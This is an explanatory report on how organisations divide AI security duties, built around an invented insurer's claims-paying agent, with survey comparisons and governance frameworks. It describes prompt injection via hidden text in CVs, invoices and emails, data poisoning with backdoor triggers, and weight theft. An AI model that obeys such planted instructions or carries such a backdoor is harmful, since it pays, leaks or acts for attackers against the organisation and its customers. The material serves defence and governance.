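# Dividing responsibility for AI security among security chiefs, AI leaders, architects, operators and red teams

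## What has to be secured, and which jobs are involved

AI security means protecting AI models, their data and the systems built on them from attackers who try to steal, manipulate or misuse them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, treats it as a subset of cybersecurity. Much of the work is the same as for other software, such as managing access rights, installing updates and planning for incidents. AI has its own standard because some of the dangers are different, including corrupted training data and hostile instructions hidden in material that a model processes.

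Securing an AI system involves the engineers who design it, the staff who run it, the testers who attack it and the executives who are accountable for its mistakes. These people usually report to different bosses, so parts of the work go undone unless someone divides it among them.

The example throughout is an invented insurer with 1,500 staff. Its claims agent reads 2,000 customer emails a day, looks up policy records and can pay claims of up to $500. An agent here is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as sending email or making payments, as well as answer questions. The insurer rents the underlying language model from a supplier, which has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on several years of the insurer's settled claims. At one payment per email, the agent could wrongly pay out at most $1 million a day (2,000 payments of $500).

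### What an attacker could go after

ETSI requires organisations that build AI systems, deploy them or control their data to keep an inventory of their assets and of how those assets connect. For the claims agent, the inventory would include:

- Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever copies them has the model. These sit on the supplier's servers, so the insurer depends on the supplier to guard them.
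- Training data and retrieved data. The settled claims shaped the model once, while emails and policy records reach it afresh with each claim. Both hold customers' personal details, and both affect what the agent does.
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of any email: which claims qualify, what evidence to ask for, when to pass a case to a person. ETSI recommends that developers log every change to it, because a small edit can alter how the whole system behaves.
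- Tool permissions, meaning what the agent may do in other systems. Here it may read the mailbox, look up policies and pay.
- Agent credentials, the keys and passwords with which the agent logs in to those systems. A thief who holds them can go straight to the payment system and has no need to fool the agent.
- Logs of what the agent read and did. Investigators need them after an incident, and ETSI obliges the deploying organisation (its own term is "System Operator") to keep them. They also contain copies of customers' emails, which makes them worth stealing.

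### How the main attacks work

Prompt injection is text planted in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The model receives its system prompt and a customer's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a blog post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because an attacker can trick it into using powers the attacker lacks. At the insurer, the hidden line would arrive with a claim and result in a payment. Filters make this less likely but don't remove the weakness.

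Practitioners rank prompt injection first. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models, and for the 2026 edition the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared expert rankings with thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP believes the count is low because security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few clear successes reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger.

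Data poisoning happens before the model reads its first email. An attacker slips malicious examples into the training data, often to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces the attacker's chosen output while the model otherwise behaves normally. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrated this with a model that misclassified security alerts. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those models are small by 2026 standards, but the paper found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage that concerns the insurer. Any invented claims that slipped past the insurer in previous years are already part of its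 training data.

Weight theft is the copying of the model itself. An intruder or a dishonest employee may take the files, or an outsider may query the model many times and use the answers to build an imitation. The risk of imitation is one reason ETSI suggests limiting how fast outside customers can query a model. The owner cannot recall a stolen copy. The thief can study it away from the supplier's monitoring and may be able to infer details of its training data, which in the insurer's case is its customers' claims.

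Excessive permissions determine how much damage other attacks can do. OWASP calls the broader problem excessive agency, meaning that a system has more functions, more access or more freedom to act alone than its task needs. It rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, described it as the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly. If the insurer's payment system enforces the $500 limit, a fooled agent can lose at most $500 at a time, but if the limit is written only in the system prompt, an attacker who can override the prompt can also override the limit.

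A separate list of agent risks from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) includes "identity and privilege abuse", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited. For example, an agent that logs in with a senior claims handler's account gets all of the handler's access.

### Security, safety and governance

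*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates AI safety from AI security by intent, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Safety means avoiding unintended harm from design flaws, bias or unfamiliar conditions, while security means resilience against deliberate attack. AI governance is the separate set of rules on who may use AI for what, and with whose approval.

The meaning of "safety" varies between sources. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety risk, and *Security-First AI* (2025) puts frameworks for accountability and ethical use under safety, where many companies would call them governance. The test of intent is useful for dividing work because it identifies risks that involve an opponent who will adapt to the defence.

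One bad payment can involve failures of security, safety and governance. Suppose an insurer receives a claim for a burst pipe, and the attached invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay at once. The agent pays $480. This is a security failure because an outsider planted the instruction. Investigators then find that the agent skips the check against the policy record whenever an invoice looks complete, so it has been paying honest customers for damage that their policies exclude. Skipping the check is a safety failure because it causes wrong payments even without an attack, and it also made the attacker's job easier. Finally, the investigators learn that management had approved the agent only for windscreen claims. The claims department had extended it to household claims in a busy month without asking anyone, which is a governance failure.

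Each failure needs a different fix, made by different people. If the insurer treats the payment only as a cyber incident, it will block the sender but keep overpaying.

### Who does what

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security into machine learning from design to monitoring, lists eight roles. They range from the business stakeholder who sets security policy to a specialist engineer who assesses security, monitors the system and leads the response to incidents. The roles cover building and running the system, but there is no auditor, and the specialist engineer both tests the defences and operates them. A company that wants independent checks needs a wider set of jobs. Titles differ between companies, so defining each job by its decisions and output is safer.

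| Job | Decides | Delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs the security programme | What security rules AI systems must meet, and how to respond to an attack | Security requirements, attack monitoring, an incident plan |
| AI leader, the executive in charge of AI strategy and delivery, often titled chief AI officer | Which AI systems to build or buy, and in what order | Working systems, with the staff and budget to maintain them |
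| Architect | A system's components, data flows and permissions, before anyone builds it | A design, and a written account of how attackers might abuse it |
| Operator, the staff who run and monitor the deployed system | When to pause the system or call for help | Daily monitoring, usable logs, the first alarm |
| Red team, a group that attacks the system with permission | Which attacks to try, and how serious each weakness is | Findings that others can reproduce |
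| Compliance officer | Which laws and internal rules apply | A record of obligations, evidence and gaps |
| Internal auditor | What to examine, without direction from management | An independent report to the board |
| Business owner, here the head of claims | What the agent is for, and whether its benefits justify its risks | A stated purpose and limits, and a signature on the risks that remain |

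The CISO's responsibilities are growing fastest. TechTarget's *From security to trust* lists ten AI duties for CISOs, including vetting suppliers, setting rules for how staff use AI, and securing agents. Many CISOs will hand the daily work to a head of AI security, a manager whose job is wholly or partly to secure AI systems. In the same article, Peter Hawes of the security firm LevelBlue advises CISOs to leave technical implementation to data science and engineering teams. CISOs who follow this advice will set requirements for systems that must be changed by staff who report to someone else.

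In this report, the person responsible for a task does the work, and the person accountable for it answers for the result. For example, an operator may be responsible for watching the agent's payments, while an executive is accountable if nobody notices a week of false payments. Several people can share responsibility for a task, but accountability works best when one person holds it. Companies often record both in a responsibility matrix, a table of tasks and roles.

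### The three lines

Many companies already separate those who take risks from those who check them, using a scheme called the three lines. The standard version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). In its 2020 position paper, the IIA gave the first line the job of providing the company's products and managing the risks that come with them. The second line contributes expertise, monitors and challenges. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and accountable to the board. The IIA replaced that paper in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*, but Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, found that the core structure had not changed. *The Three Lines in 2026*, by the risk software company Protecht, summarizes the model more simply: the first line makes decisions, the second improves them and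 the third gives assurance over how the company makes them.

At the insurer, the head of claims, the AI leader, the architect and the operators belong to the first line, and the compliance officer belongs to the second. The CISO is harder to place because the IIA named information security among the second line's specialities, yet a CISO's staff also run defences day to day, which is first-line work. The IIA allowed such blends and described the lines as roles, not as boxes on an organisation chart. It also warned that the second line is never fully independent of management, whoever it reports to. A red team that reports to the CISO is not fully independent of management either.

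*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) is the usual reference for applying the scheme to AI developers. Others, including the consultancy PwC, had already suggested doing so, but Schuett found no earlier proposal detailed enough to follow. In his version, the first line is research and product development. Responsibility starts with the manager of a single AI product or research project and rises to the executive in charge of products or research, who holds what he calls ultimate responsibility and this report calls accountability. An insurer would probably start with the lines it already has. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 96% of the financial institutions reported using the scheme.

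### Where the jobs sit

In the burst-pipe case, the people who can change the system, those who can recognise attacks and those who answer for losses work in different departments, and each department measures its performance differently. The architect, who works for the AI leader, could narrow the agent's permissions in an afternoon but never sees the email. The CISO's analysts would recognise the hidden line as an attack but cannot edit the system prompt. The head of claims answers for the $480 but sees only one more paid claim among hundreds.

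Aaron Weismann, CISO of the American health system Main Line Health, described the same split to TechTarget. He worries about data leaking out or attackers poisoning it. Legal and compliance staff look at regulation and permissions, data scientists at accuracy, and product teams at adoption and efficiency. According to the article, it is not always clear who is responsible for responding when an AI system fails.

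Auditors have a similar complaint about risk in general. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) warns that risks spanning the whole enterprise become harder to detect when each function keeps its information to itself. It cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60% worked in organisations that had not begun to coordinate their checks or were at an early stage, and 9% reported a mature effort. The survey asked about formal programmes, so it may miss companies whose managers share information informally.

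Reporting lines alone do not close the gap. Schuett relays a criticism of the three lines, that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. The insurer's compliance officer could read the AI team's report every month without learning that the agent had started paying for burst pipes.

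## Who is accountable at the top: the security chief and the AI leader

In the burst-pipe case, the architect, the CISO's analysts and the head of claims may share no boss below the chief executive. Chief executives rarely have time to argue over one agent's permissions, so someone below them must be accountable for AI security. The usual candidates are the CISO and the AI leader. In a company without a chief AI officer, the AI leader may be the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's technology and is often the CISO's boss.

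### Four arrangements

Some companies make the CISO the owner. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues that "The AI mission belongs to the CISO" because security leaders combine technical depth, experience of managing risk and a view across departments. IANS sells research and advice to security leaders, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A more practical argument is that the CISO's team already watches for attacks and responds to incidents, so a company that puts someone else in charge may pay for the same work twice. A 2026 survey of over 300 security professionals by Zeltser and Sounil Yu offers some support, since respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had (Zeltser, *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*).

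This arrangement tends to fail when the CISO becomes a checkpoint at the end of the project. The CISO can reject the claims agent but cannot rebuild it, and nobody blames the security office for a backlog of claims. Brian Blakley, CISO at Bellini Capital, acknowledges in Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance and the limits of patching* that a CISO can reduce exposure with controls that stall a project, without ever proving that the delay was worth it. Workload makes the problem worse. In IANS's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (2026), 52% of 662 CISOs said their scope was no longer fully manageable.

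Other companies make the AI leader accountable and have the CISO advise. The AI leader controls the engineers and the budget, so they can narrow an agent's permissions without negotiating with another department. According to The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders*, CIOs lead on AI security because they typically oversee the first adoption of a technology and address governance and safety at that stage.

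The weakness of giving the CISO only an advisory role is that the executive who wants the launch also judges whether the system is safe to launch. The CISO then has to rely on persuasion, usually close to a deadline. Business Today's *TrendAI flags rising AI adoption risks as enterprises move faster than security* describes a survey in which nearly 80% of 200 Indian business and IT decision-makers had felt pressure to approve AI projects despite security risks. TrendAI, which commissioned the survey, sells security products, and the respondents presumably worked under many different divisions of authority. Still, a CISO without a veto is badly placed to resist such pressure.

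The two executives can also share the job by dividing the decisions between them. Deloitte recommends that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner. It also recommends mapping who can approve deployment, who can pause the system and whom they must consult. The CISO helps define the controls but does not become the default owner of the business result. Deloitte still wants one person accountable for that result, so the executives share only the work and the decisions.

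Sharing accountability fails when each owner thinks a problem belongs to the other. Yonatan Zunger, the deputy CISO for AI at Microsoft, describes a security team that calls something a privacy problem and a privacy team that calls it a security problem, so nobody fixes it. At the insurer, the CISO might see the hidden instruction in the invoice as a fault in the model, while the AI leader sees it as a cyberattack. The other common failure is deadlock, where both executives recognise the problem but neither can overrule the other.

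Finally, a company can place a head of AI security or a deputy CISO inside the AI organisation. This person sits with the engineers, knows the system in detail and hears about changes before they go live. Marshall Erwin, CISO of the cloud company Fastly, supports this approach in Fastly's *The AI Speed Tax* (2026), saying that if a team has to come for approval, "then I probably already failed". In SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, Ann Johnson of Microsoft recalls that large global banks have long had a similar role, the business information security officer, with one for retail banking and another for wealthy clients, for instance.

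An embedded manager may adopt the AI team's point of view, especially if the AI leader decides the manager's pay. Or engineers may start to exclude the manager if they see them as the CISO's informant. The arrangement also doesn't settle which executive is accountable when the manager and the AI leader disagree, so the company still has to choose among the other three arrangements.

### What companies have chosen

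The most recent figures come from a survey of how companies organise security, published on October 20, 2026 by IANS and the executive search firm Artico Search. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 65% of companies with annual revenue of $10 billion or more have a head of AI security. Only 18% have made it a dedicated position, and the other 47% combine it with another leadership job. The role exists at just 9% of companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 6% of those below $1 billion.

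Based on these numbers, leading AI security still seems to be mostly an extra duty. Among the large companies that have a head of AI security, nearly three in four gave the job to someone who already had another. An insurer with 1,500 staff would almost certainly fall below the $10 billion line, where more than nine in ten companies have no such head. Its CISO would probably ask an existing manager to take on AI systems, and should then say which of that manager's old duties will stop.

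Accountability for AI governance as a whole is less settled. The CISO holds it in 26% of small companies, 11% of medium ones and 7% of large ones. Large companies most often give it to the chief AI officer, but only 22% do so. In each size band, 14% to 19% of companies have no single accountable executive. If each company gave one answer, more than half of the large ones must hold some other executive accountable. In addition, 43% to 48% of companies have no plans for a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

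Staffing plausibly explains the fall from 26% to 7%. A small company may have nobody besides the CISO with the time or knowledge to take on AI governance, whereas a large one can afford a chief AI officer, a chief data officer and a legal department. Small companies may therefore have chosen the CISO by default, so their example is weak evidence that the CISO is a good choice.

### Why the surveys disagree

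Other surveys give very different results. Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* found that 96% of CISOs are responsible for AI governance and risk management, and concluded that they are the "de facto AI policy leaders" of their organisations. Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) ranked CIOs first for AI security, at 29%, and CISOs fourth, at 14.5%. Sutherland (2025) reported in *A Lack of AI Governance Leads to Additional Security Risks* that the Proofpoint survey first appeared under the name of the security company Acuvity.

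| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result for the CISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | 650 CISOs in nine countries, July and August 2025 | The CISO's own responsibilities | 96% responsible for AI governance and risk management |
| Acuvity, now Proofpoint | 275 senior US staff in security, IT, risk and compliance, August and September 2025 | Who has primary responsibility for AI security, with one answer allowed | 14.5%, behind the CIO (29%), the chief data officer (17.4%) and infrastructure teams (15%) |
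| IANS and Artico Search, in Infosecurity Magazine | Companies in three revenue bands, published October 2026 | Who has primary accountability for AI governance | 7% to 26%, depending on company size |
| Zeltser and Yu | Over 300 security professionals, 2026 | Who is primarily accountable for AI security decisions | Fewer than half |

Much of the conflict comes from the difference between doing part of a job and answering for all of it. A CISO who drafts the AI policy and sits on the AI committee can truthfully claim responsibility for AI governance, even if the chief AI officer is accountable for it. Such a case would count towards both Splunk's 96% and the 93% of large companies where IANS found that the CISO is not primarily accountable. In the same Splunk survey, 85% of CISOs said secure software development falls under them, though other people write most of the software. The 96% therefore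 shows that CISOs nearly always take part in AI governance, but not that they lead it.

The surveys also covered different subjects. IANS and Splunk asked about governance, which includes matters such as bias and transparency that many CISOs regard as outside their field. Acuvity, Zeltser and Yu asked about security, where one would expect more respondents to name the CISO. Zeltser and Yu's respondents put the CISO or central security leadership first, but Acuvity's did not.

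Acuvity split the technology side into several answers. The CIO, the infrastructure team and the chief technology officer (12.3%) add up to 56% for technology departments, against 14.5% for security. But 64% of the 662 CISOs IANS surveyed report to IT leadership, so a respondent who chose "CIO/IT Org" may work at a company where the CISO does all the work and reports to the CIO. Acuvity's respondents, who included CIOs and chief data officers, may also be inclined to name their own departments, as may Zeltser and Yu's security professionals.

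Acuvity's published wording also calls for some caution. The report labels its question on likely AI incidents "select one only", but the answers add up to about 300%, so respondents must have chosen several. The ownership answers add up to 98%, which is consistent with one choice per respondent.

The surveys differ less on how often nobody is clearly in charge. About one in eight of Zeltser and Yu's respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was accountable. In Acuvity's survey, 10.1% described responsibility as shared. Together with the 14% to 19% that IANS found for governance, these figures suggest that roughly a tenth to a quarter of organisations have no single leader accountable for AI security.

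### Microsoft's deputy CISOs

Microsoft has the best-documented version of the embedded arrangement, which it adopted after hackers linked to China breached its systems in the summer of 2023 and stole 60,000 emails from the US State Department. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, called the breach entirely preventable and blamed a culture at Microsoft that put speed to market ahead of security.

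In its September 2024 progress report, *Securing our future*, Microsoft announced that it had created a Cybersecurity Governance Council of deputy CISOs under its CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy. The council is responsible for the company's overall cyber risk, defence and compliance. Senior leaders review security progress every week, the board receives an update every quarter, and part of senior leaders' pay depends on security.

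There were 13 deputies at first, covering areas such as the Azure cloud service, AI and gaming. Four were new hires and nine were existing staff with changed duties, according to IT Brew (2024), and Tsyganskiy said the posts were a way to scale a job that covers the whole company. SecurityWeek later counted 14. Each deputy reports to Tsyganskiy and, where relevant, to the head of the product concerned. Mark Russinovich, the deputy for Azure, also reports to Scott Guthrie, the executive vice president for cloud and AI, who reports to the chief executive. Reporting to both should give Guthrie expert advice about his own products while Tsyganskiy keeps a view of the whole company. Russinovich told SecurityWeek that some decisions about risk need deep expertise and long conversations with engineering leaders, which no single CISO could manage across a company of Microsoft's size.

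Zunger's job covers more than security. The full title in Microsoft's *Yonatan Zunger posts* is Deputy CISO and corporate vice president of AI Safety and Security. Zunger's team does research, builds infrastructure, teaches other staff, contributes to policy and provides AI expertise during incident response. It also tests and vets all generative AI software that Microsoft releases. Putting safety and security under one executive follows from Zunger's complaint about artificial boundaries. The burst-pipe case supports combining them, because the insurer would have needed to connect a hidden instruction (security) with a skipped policy check (safety).

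The council has since added deputies for suppliers and third parties, for business functions, marketing and finance, and for compliance with EU cybersecurity law, according to Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report*. Tsyganskiy also promoted two executives to "operating CISO", one for core infrastructure and corporate applications and the other for operations and compliance, SecurityWeek reported in *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense*. The red teams still reported directly to Tsyganskiy, which keeps the people who attack a product out of the product head's chain of command.

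Johnson and Russinovich did not tell SecurityWeek what happens when a deputy's two bosses disagree, though such disagreements would probably strain the design. The insurer could not copy the council, but it could copy the double reporting line by having one engineer in the AI team report on security matters to the CISO as well as to the AI leader.

### How US federal agencies divide the job

US federal agencies have less freedom to choose. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes the head of each agency responsible for information security and has the agency's CIO appoint a senior information security officer. The White House Office of Management and Budget created a separate line of responsibility for AI in April 2025, when its memorandum M-25-21 directed each agency to name a chief AI officer. Large agencies also had to set up an AI governance board that included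 cybersecurity among the functions represented.

The memorandum set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. It let the chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular system, after a written decision based on that system's risks. Such a waiver does not release the agency from its duties under the 2014 Act. The result resembles the shared arrangement, because the AI leader has power over AI-specific safeguards while the security officer's authority comes from a different source and runs through the CIO.

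### Accountability without control

Many security leaders object that companies hold CISOs accountable for things outside the CISO's control. Fastly's survey of 2,000 IT decision-makers found that 73% of organisations hold the CISO ultimately responsible for breaches. Incident handling is spread much more widely, with IT operations involved at 69% of organisations and cybersecurity teams at 64%. Respondents were evenly split, 43% to 43%, on whether it was clear who was responsible for incidents.

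The mismatch is sharper in companies that Fastly calls AI-first, which built AI into their core processes from the start. There, 79% hold the CISO responsible, compared with 57% elsewhere, and 51% report confusion over who handles incident response, compared with 23%. These figures cover all breaches, not only attacks on AI systems. Splunk found that 78% of CISOs worried about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier.

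Companies have often responded by protecting the executive. In Fastly's survey, 94% had changed their policies because of growing CISO accountability. Some 45% offered security staff more legal support and 42% promised closer scrutiny of security disclosures, while 44% included the CISO in strategic decisions. Erwin called the defensive measures "little more than self-preservation", and legal support for the CISO does not narrow the claims agent's permissions.

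One response is to keep the CISO accountable and give them the power they lack. An article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that the teams that control the systems and budgets must share responsibility. It recommends that after a breach, boards ask whether the organisation gave the CISO the means to address the risk, and who accepted the risk if action was delayed. This is fair to the CISO but hard to do fully. A CISO with full control over the insurer's AI engineers would in effect be a second AI leader, with the same temptation to approve their own work.

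Others would make the CISO accountable for less. Mark Weatherford, head of cybersecurity policy at Nvidia, told a conference in October 2026 that the CISO rarely owns the business risk of deploying AI but must make sure leaders understand who does, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Blakley's company wrote down how accountability was divided before it let an AI agent phone customers. The business owner who authorised the agent is accountable for what it does. The CIO, the chief technology officer and the CISO each answer for their own controls, and IT, security and legal staff restore systems and investigate.

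Under Blakley's division, the head of claims would answer for the losses from a week of false payments at the insurer, having authorised the agent to pay. The CISO would answer for monitoring that missed the attack, and the AI leader for any permission wider than the approved design. This reply is more convincing because it holds each executive responsible for something they can change, but it works only if the business owner has real authority. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* warns against an owner who is only a name in an inventory record. A head of claims who can't switch off the agent, or doesn't understand what it can do, would be in the position that CISOs complain about now.

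A third group favours making executives jointly accountable. Peter Sprenger, a field chief technology officer at Splunk, argues that a company manages risk better when the CISO is partly responsible for business results and every executive has a stake in security. In Splunk's survey, 62% of CISOs named key security initiatives as an area where joint accountability adds the most value. But CISOs have an interest in sharing accountability, because they would otherwise take the blame alone. Joint accountability also lets each executive blame the others after a failure, so it is safer if there is still a named owner.

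### What the two executives should settle in writing

Whichever arrangement a company picks, the CISO and the AI leader will disagree about particular systems. They need to agree beforehand on who accepts risk, who can block a release, who holds the budget and who breaks a deadlock. The insurer might settle these four questions as follows.

| Decision | Who decides | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a known risk | Head of claims | In writing, with the CISO's opinion attached and an expiry date |
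| Block a release | CISO | Only on grounds agreed before the project starts; the AI leader can appeal |
| Spend on security | AI leader for changes to the agent, CISO for attack monitoring and testing | Both budgets fixed before work begins |
| Break a deadlock | Chief operating officer | Within five working days; the release waits until then |

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to go ahead with a known, unfixed risk. That person should be the business owner, who benefits from the system and is accountable for its results. If the CISO signs instead, the CISO becomes accountable for a risk taken for the head of claims' benefit. The acceptance needs an expiry date because an agent's duties change, as they did when the claims department extended its agent to household claims.

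Companies often use the power to block a release. In a poll of 201 senior US security leaders for Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), 82% said that their organisation had paused an AI deployment over security in the past year. Companies can attach this power to a release gate, which a system may not pass until it meets set conditions and a named person signs. Because the conditions are fixed, the AI leader knows what to build, and the CISO does not have to defend each refusal as a matter of judgment. The authority to stop a running system is separate, because an operator may need to use it within minutes.

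Teams can ignore a security requirement that has no funding. Control of the budget also seems to matter to CISOs' confidence. In IANS (2026), a survey of 113 CISOs, 81% of those who felt optimistic about managing AI risk controlled the AI security budget, against 50% of the pessimists. The two executives should also decide who will pay to clean up after an incident. In Blakley's scheme, the original funding source covers the cost, whether that is a business unit, the technology budget, an incident reserve or an insurance policy. Blakley says many organisations have not written this down.

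When the CISO and the AI leader cannot agree, a named person needs to decide by a deadline, because delay favours one side. It favours the AI leader if a system goes live on schedule unless somebody stops it, and the CISO if the system cannot go live without a signature. The person who decides must also rank above both of them, which is hard to arrange when 64% of CISOs report to IT leadership. If the CIO is both the AI leader and the CISO's boss, a CISO who appeals to their boss is appealing to the other party in the dispute. Half of organisations have an AI governance committee, according to IANS. A committee can hear the arguments, but one member should make the final decision.

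Suppose the CISO finds that the agent's $500 payment limit exists only in the system prompt, and blocks the launch. The AI leader replies that moving the limit into the payment system will take six weeks. The head of claims is willing to accept the risk in the meantime, so the dispute goes to the chief operating officer, who has five working days to decide. The COO might let the agent start on time but have staff approve its payments until engineers have moved the limit. The CISO and the AI leader would have had little reason to offer that compromise while each hoped to win outright.

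A shared measure of success can make such disputes less common. Companies tend to judge CIOs on adoption and delivery, and CISOs on losses avoided. Blakley has seen both executives meet their targets while the business loses. The best shared measure Blakley has seen, at a billion-dollar company close to the insurance industry, is the percentage of critical initiatives that teams deliver within agreed financial and operational limits, with material risks either addressed or explicitly accepted by the accountable business owner.

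The phrase "explicitly accepted" makes this measure easy to game. Suppose the insurer has ten critical AI projects and delivers nine within their limits. In five it fixed the material risks, and in four the business owner signed to accept them. The score is 90%, and it would still be 90% if the owners had accepted the risks in all nine. Blakley never counts acceptance as a fix, since it leaves the company just as exposed. Reporting the five and the four separately would show the board how much of the score comes from accepting risks rather than fixing them.

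Blakley also proposes that executives define success before the pilot starts, so that nobody can adjust the target to match the result, and that they score each project again after launch, in case it creates security or operating costs later. If one of the insurer's nine projects was later found to pay false claims, the score would drop to 80%. These rules come from one CISO's experience and leave at least one loophole, because an executive can still improve the percentage by declaring a troubled project non-critical. The insurer could close it by fixing the list of critical projects at the start of the year and requiring both executives to agree before removing one.

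## Writing down who does what, inside the organisation and with suppliers

The CISO and the AI leader can settle the four big decisions between themselves, but securing the claims agent also involves many smaller tasks, some of which belong to a supplier. The insurer cannot patch a model that runs on the supplier's servers, for example, so it needs a written record of who does what that covers the supplier as well as its own staff.

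### Six steps

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how to write such a record. Contributors to the framework include Cisco, IBM, Meta and Anthropic. Its advice can be summarised as six steps, in practical order.

1. Make an inventory of AI systems. Include planned systems and those that staff adopted without asking, because a system missing from the list has no owner at all.
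2. Split each system into components. For the claims agent, the assets listed earlier, from the model weights to the logs, are a good start. The agent as a whole is too big an item, since part of it runs at the supplier.
3. Name one accountable party for each component. Inside the company this should be a person, and outside it a company with a named contact.
4. List who does the work. Several people can share a task, including people who report to different executives.
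5. Attach the evidence that someone did it. CoSAI accepts five kinds: governance documents, technical records, operating logs, test results and certificates from third parties. For tool permissions, the insurer might file the current list and the date when someone last compared it with the payment system's settings.
6. Set a review date. CoSAI recommends a quarterly review for agents that act without approval for each step. A new duty should trigger a review sooner, as the move to household claims would have done.

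The third step causes most of the arguments, and most of CoSAI's framework is about it.

### Layers, personas and what the customer buys

Cloud companies have long published frameworks that divide security duties between themselves and their customers. Earlier versions for AI had three layers, and CoSAI's has five. The top layer, business and usage, covers rules, legal duties and staff training. Below it are information (the data and who may use it), the application built around the model, the platform that runs the model, and the model provider. Requirements pass downwards, so a legal duty in the top layer to explain claims decisions may require detailed logs from the platform.

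CoSAI also defines eight "personas", or types of party that can hold duties. The insurer would fill several of them itself.

| Persona | Main duties | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| AI system users | Follow the rules, report odd behaviour | Claims staff |
| AI system governance | Set security rules, keep a risk register, plan for incidents | CISO and compliance officer |
| Data provider | Check the data's quality and origin, classify it | Claims department |
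| Application developer | Validate inputs, filter outputs, control access | AI leader's team |
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Supply secure software for the agent's planning and tool use | AI leader's team, or the supplier if the insurer uses its agent software |
| Model provider | Train and test the model, disclose weaknesses | Model supplier |
| AI model serving | Run the model securely, protect its connections | Model supplier |
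| AI platform provider | Secure the computers and storage underneath | Model supplier or its cloud company |

The customer's share of responsibility depends on what it buys. With a managed application such as Microsoft Copilot, the customer handles usage rules, data classification and configuration, and the provider does nearly everything else. On a platform such as AWS Bedrock, the customer also designs the application and its safety systems, and evaluates the model before choosing it. A customer that runs its own model on rented servers is also responsible for the guardrails (rules and filters that limit what the model does), the monitoring and the software that serves the model.

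Accountability for the system prompt, for example, depends on the type of service. The company that developed a managed application is accountable for its system prompt, but on a platform or rented servers the customer is accountable. The insurer's arrangement is closest to a platform, so the insurer is accountable for its agent's system prompt even though it did not train the model.

CoSAI's one-page summary of these arrangements contradicts itself. It marks every layer as "provider-managed" on the provider's side, even where it makes a customer running its own model fully accountable for that layer. The longer lists in the appendix are a better basis for a contract.

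CoSAI spreads adoption over three phases. In the first 30 days, a company lists its systems and suppliers, reviews past incidents and contracts, and adapts the framework to its industry. Over the next 90 days, it sets up a committee with a lead for each layer and one accountable executive, updates supplier contracts, puts controls in place and rehearses an incident with its suppliers. The last phase runs for 12 months and consists mainly of regular reviews. One month for updating contracts looks optimistic, since a supplier has little reason to reopen a contract before it expires. The insurer could record the gaps in its contracts now and raise them at renewal.

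### A chatbot that leaks personal data

CoSAI's main example is a customer-service chatbot with access to a database of personal details. A prompt injection gets past the guardrails and the chatbot reveals the data. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties:

- The model provider, for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card, a description that comes with the model.
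- The platform provider, for keeping its customers' systems apart so that the damage cannot spread.
- The application developer, for the guardrails, input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation, for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot could reach, and having an incident plan.

The insurer is both the application developer and the deploying organisation. Suppose a customer's email contains hidden instructions to retrieve a neighbour's policy record. If the architect has limited lookups to the sender's own policy, the agent can't retrieve that record, however the model responds. If the agent can look up any policy, the insurer is at fault both as deployer, because its compliance officer and head of claims allowed too much access, and as developer, because its AI team built that access.

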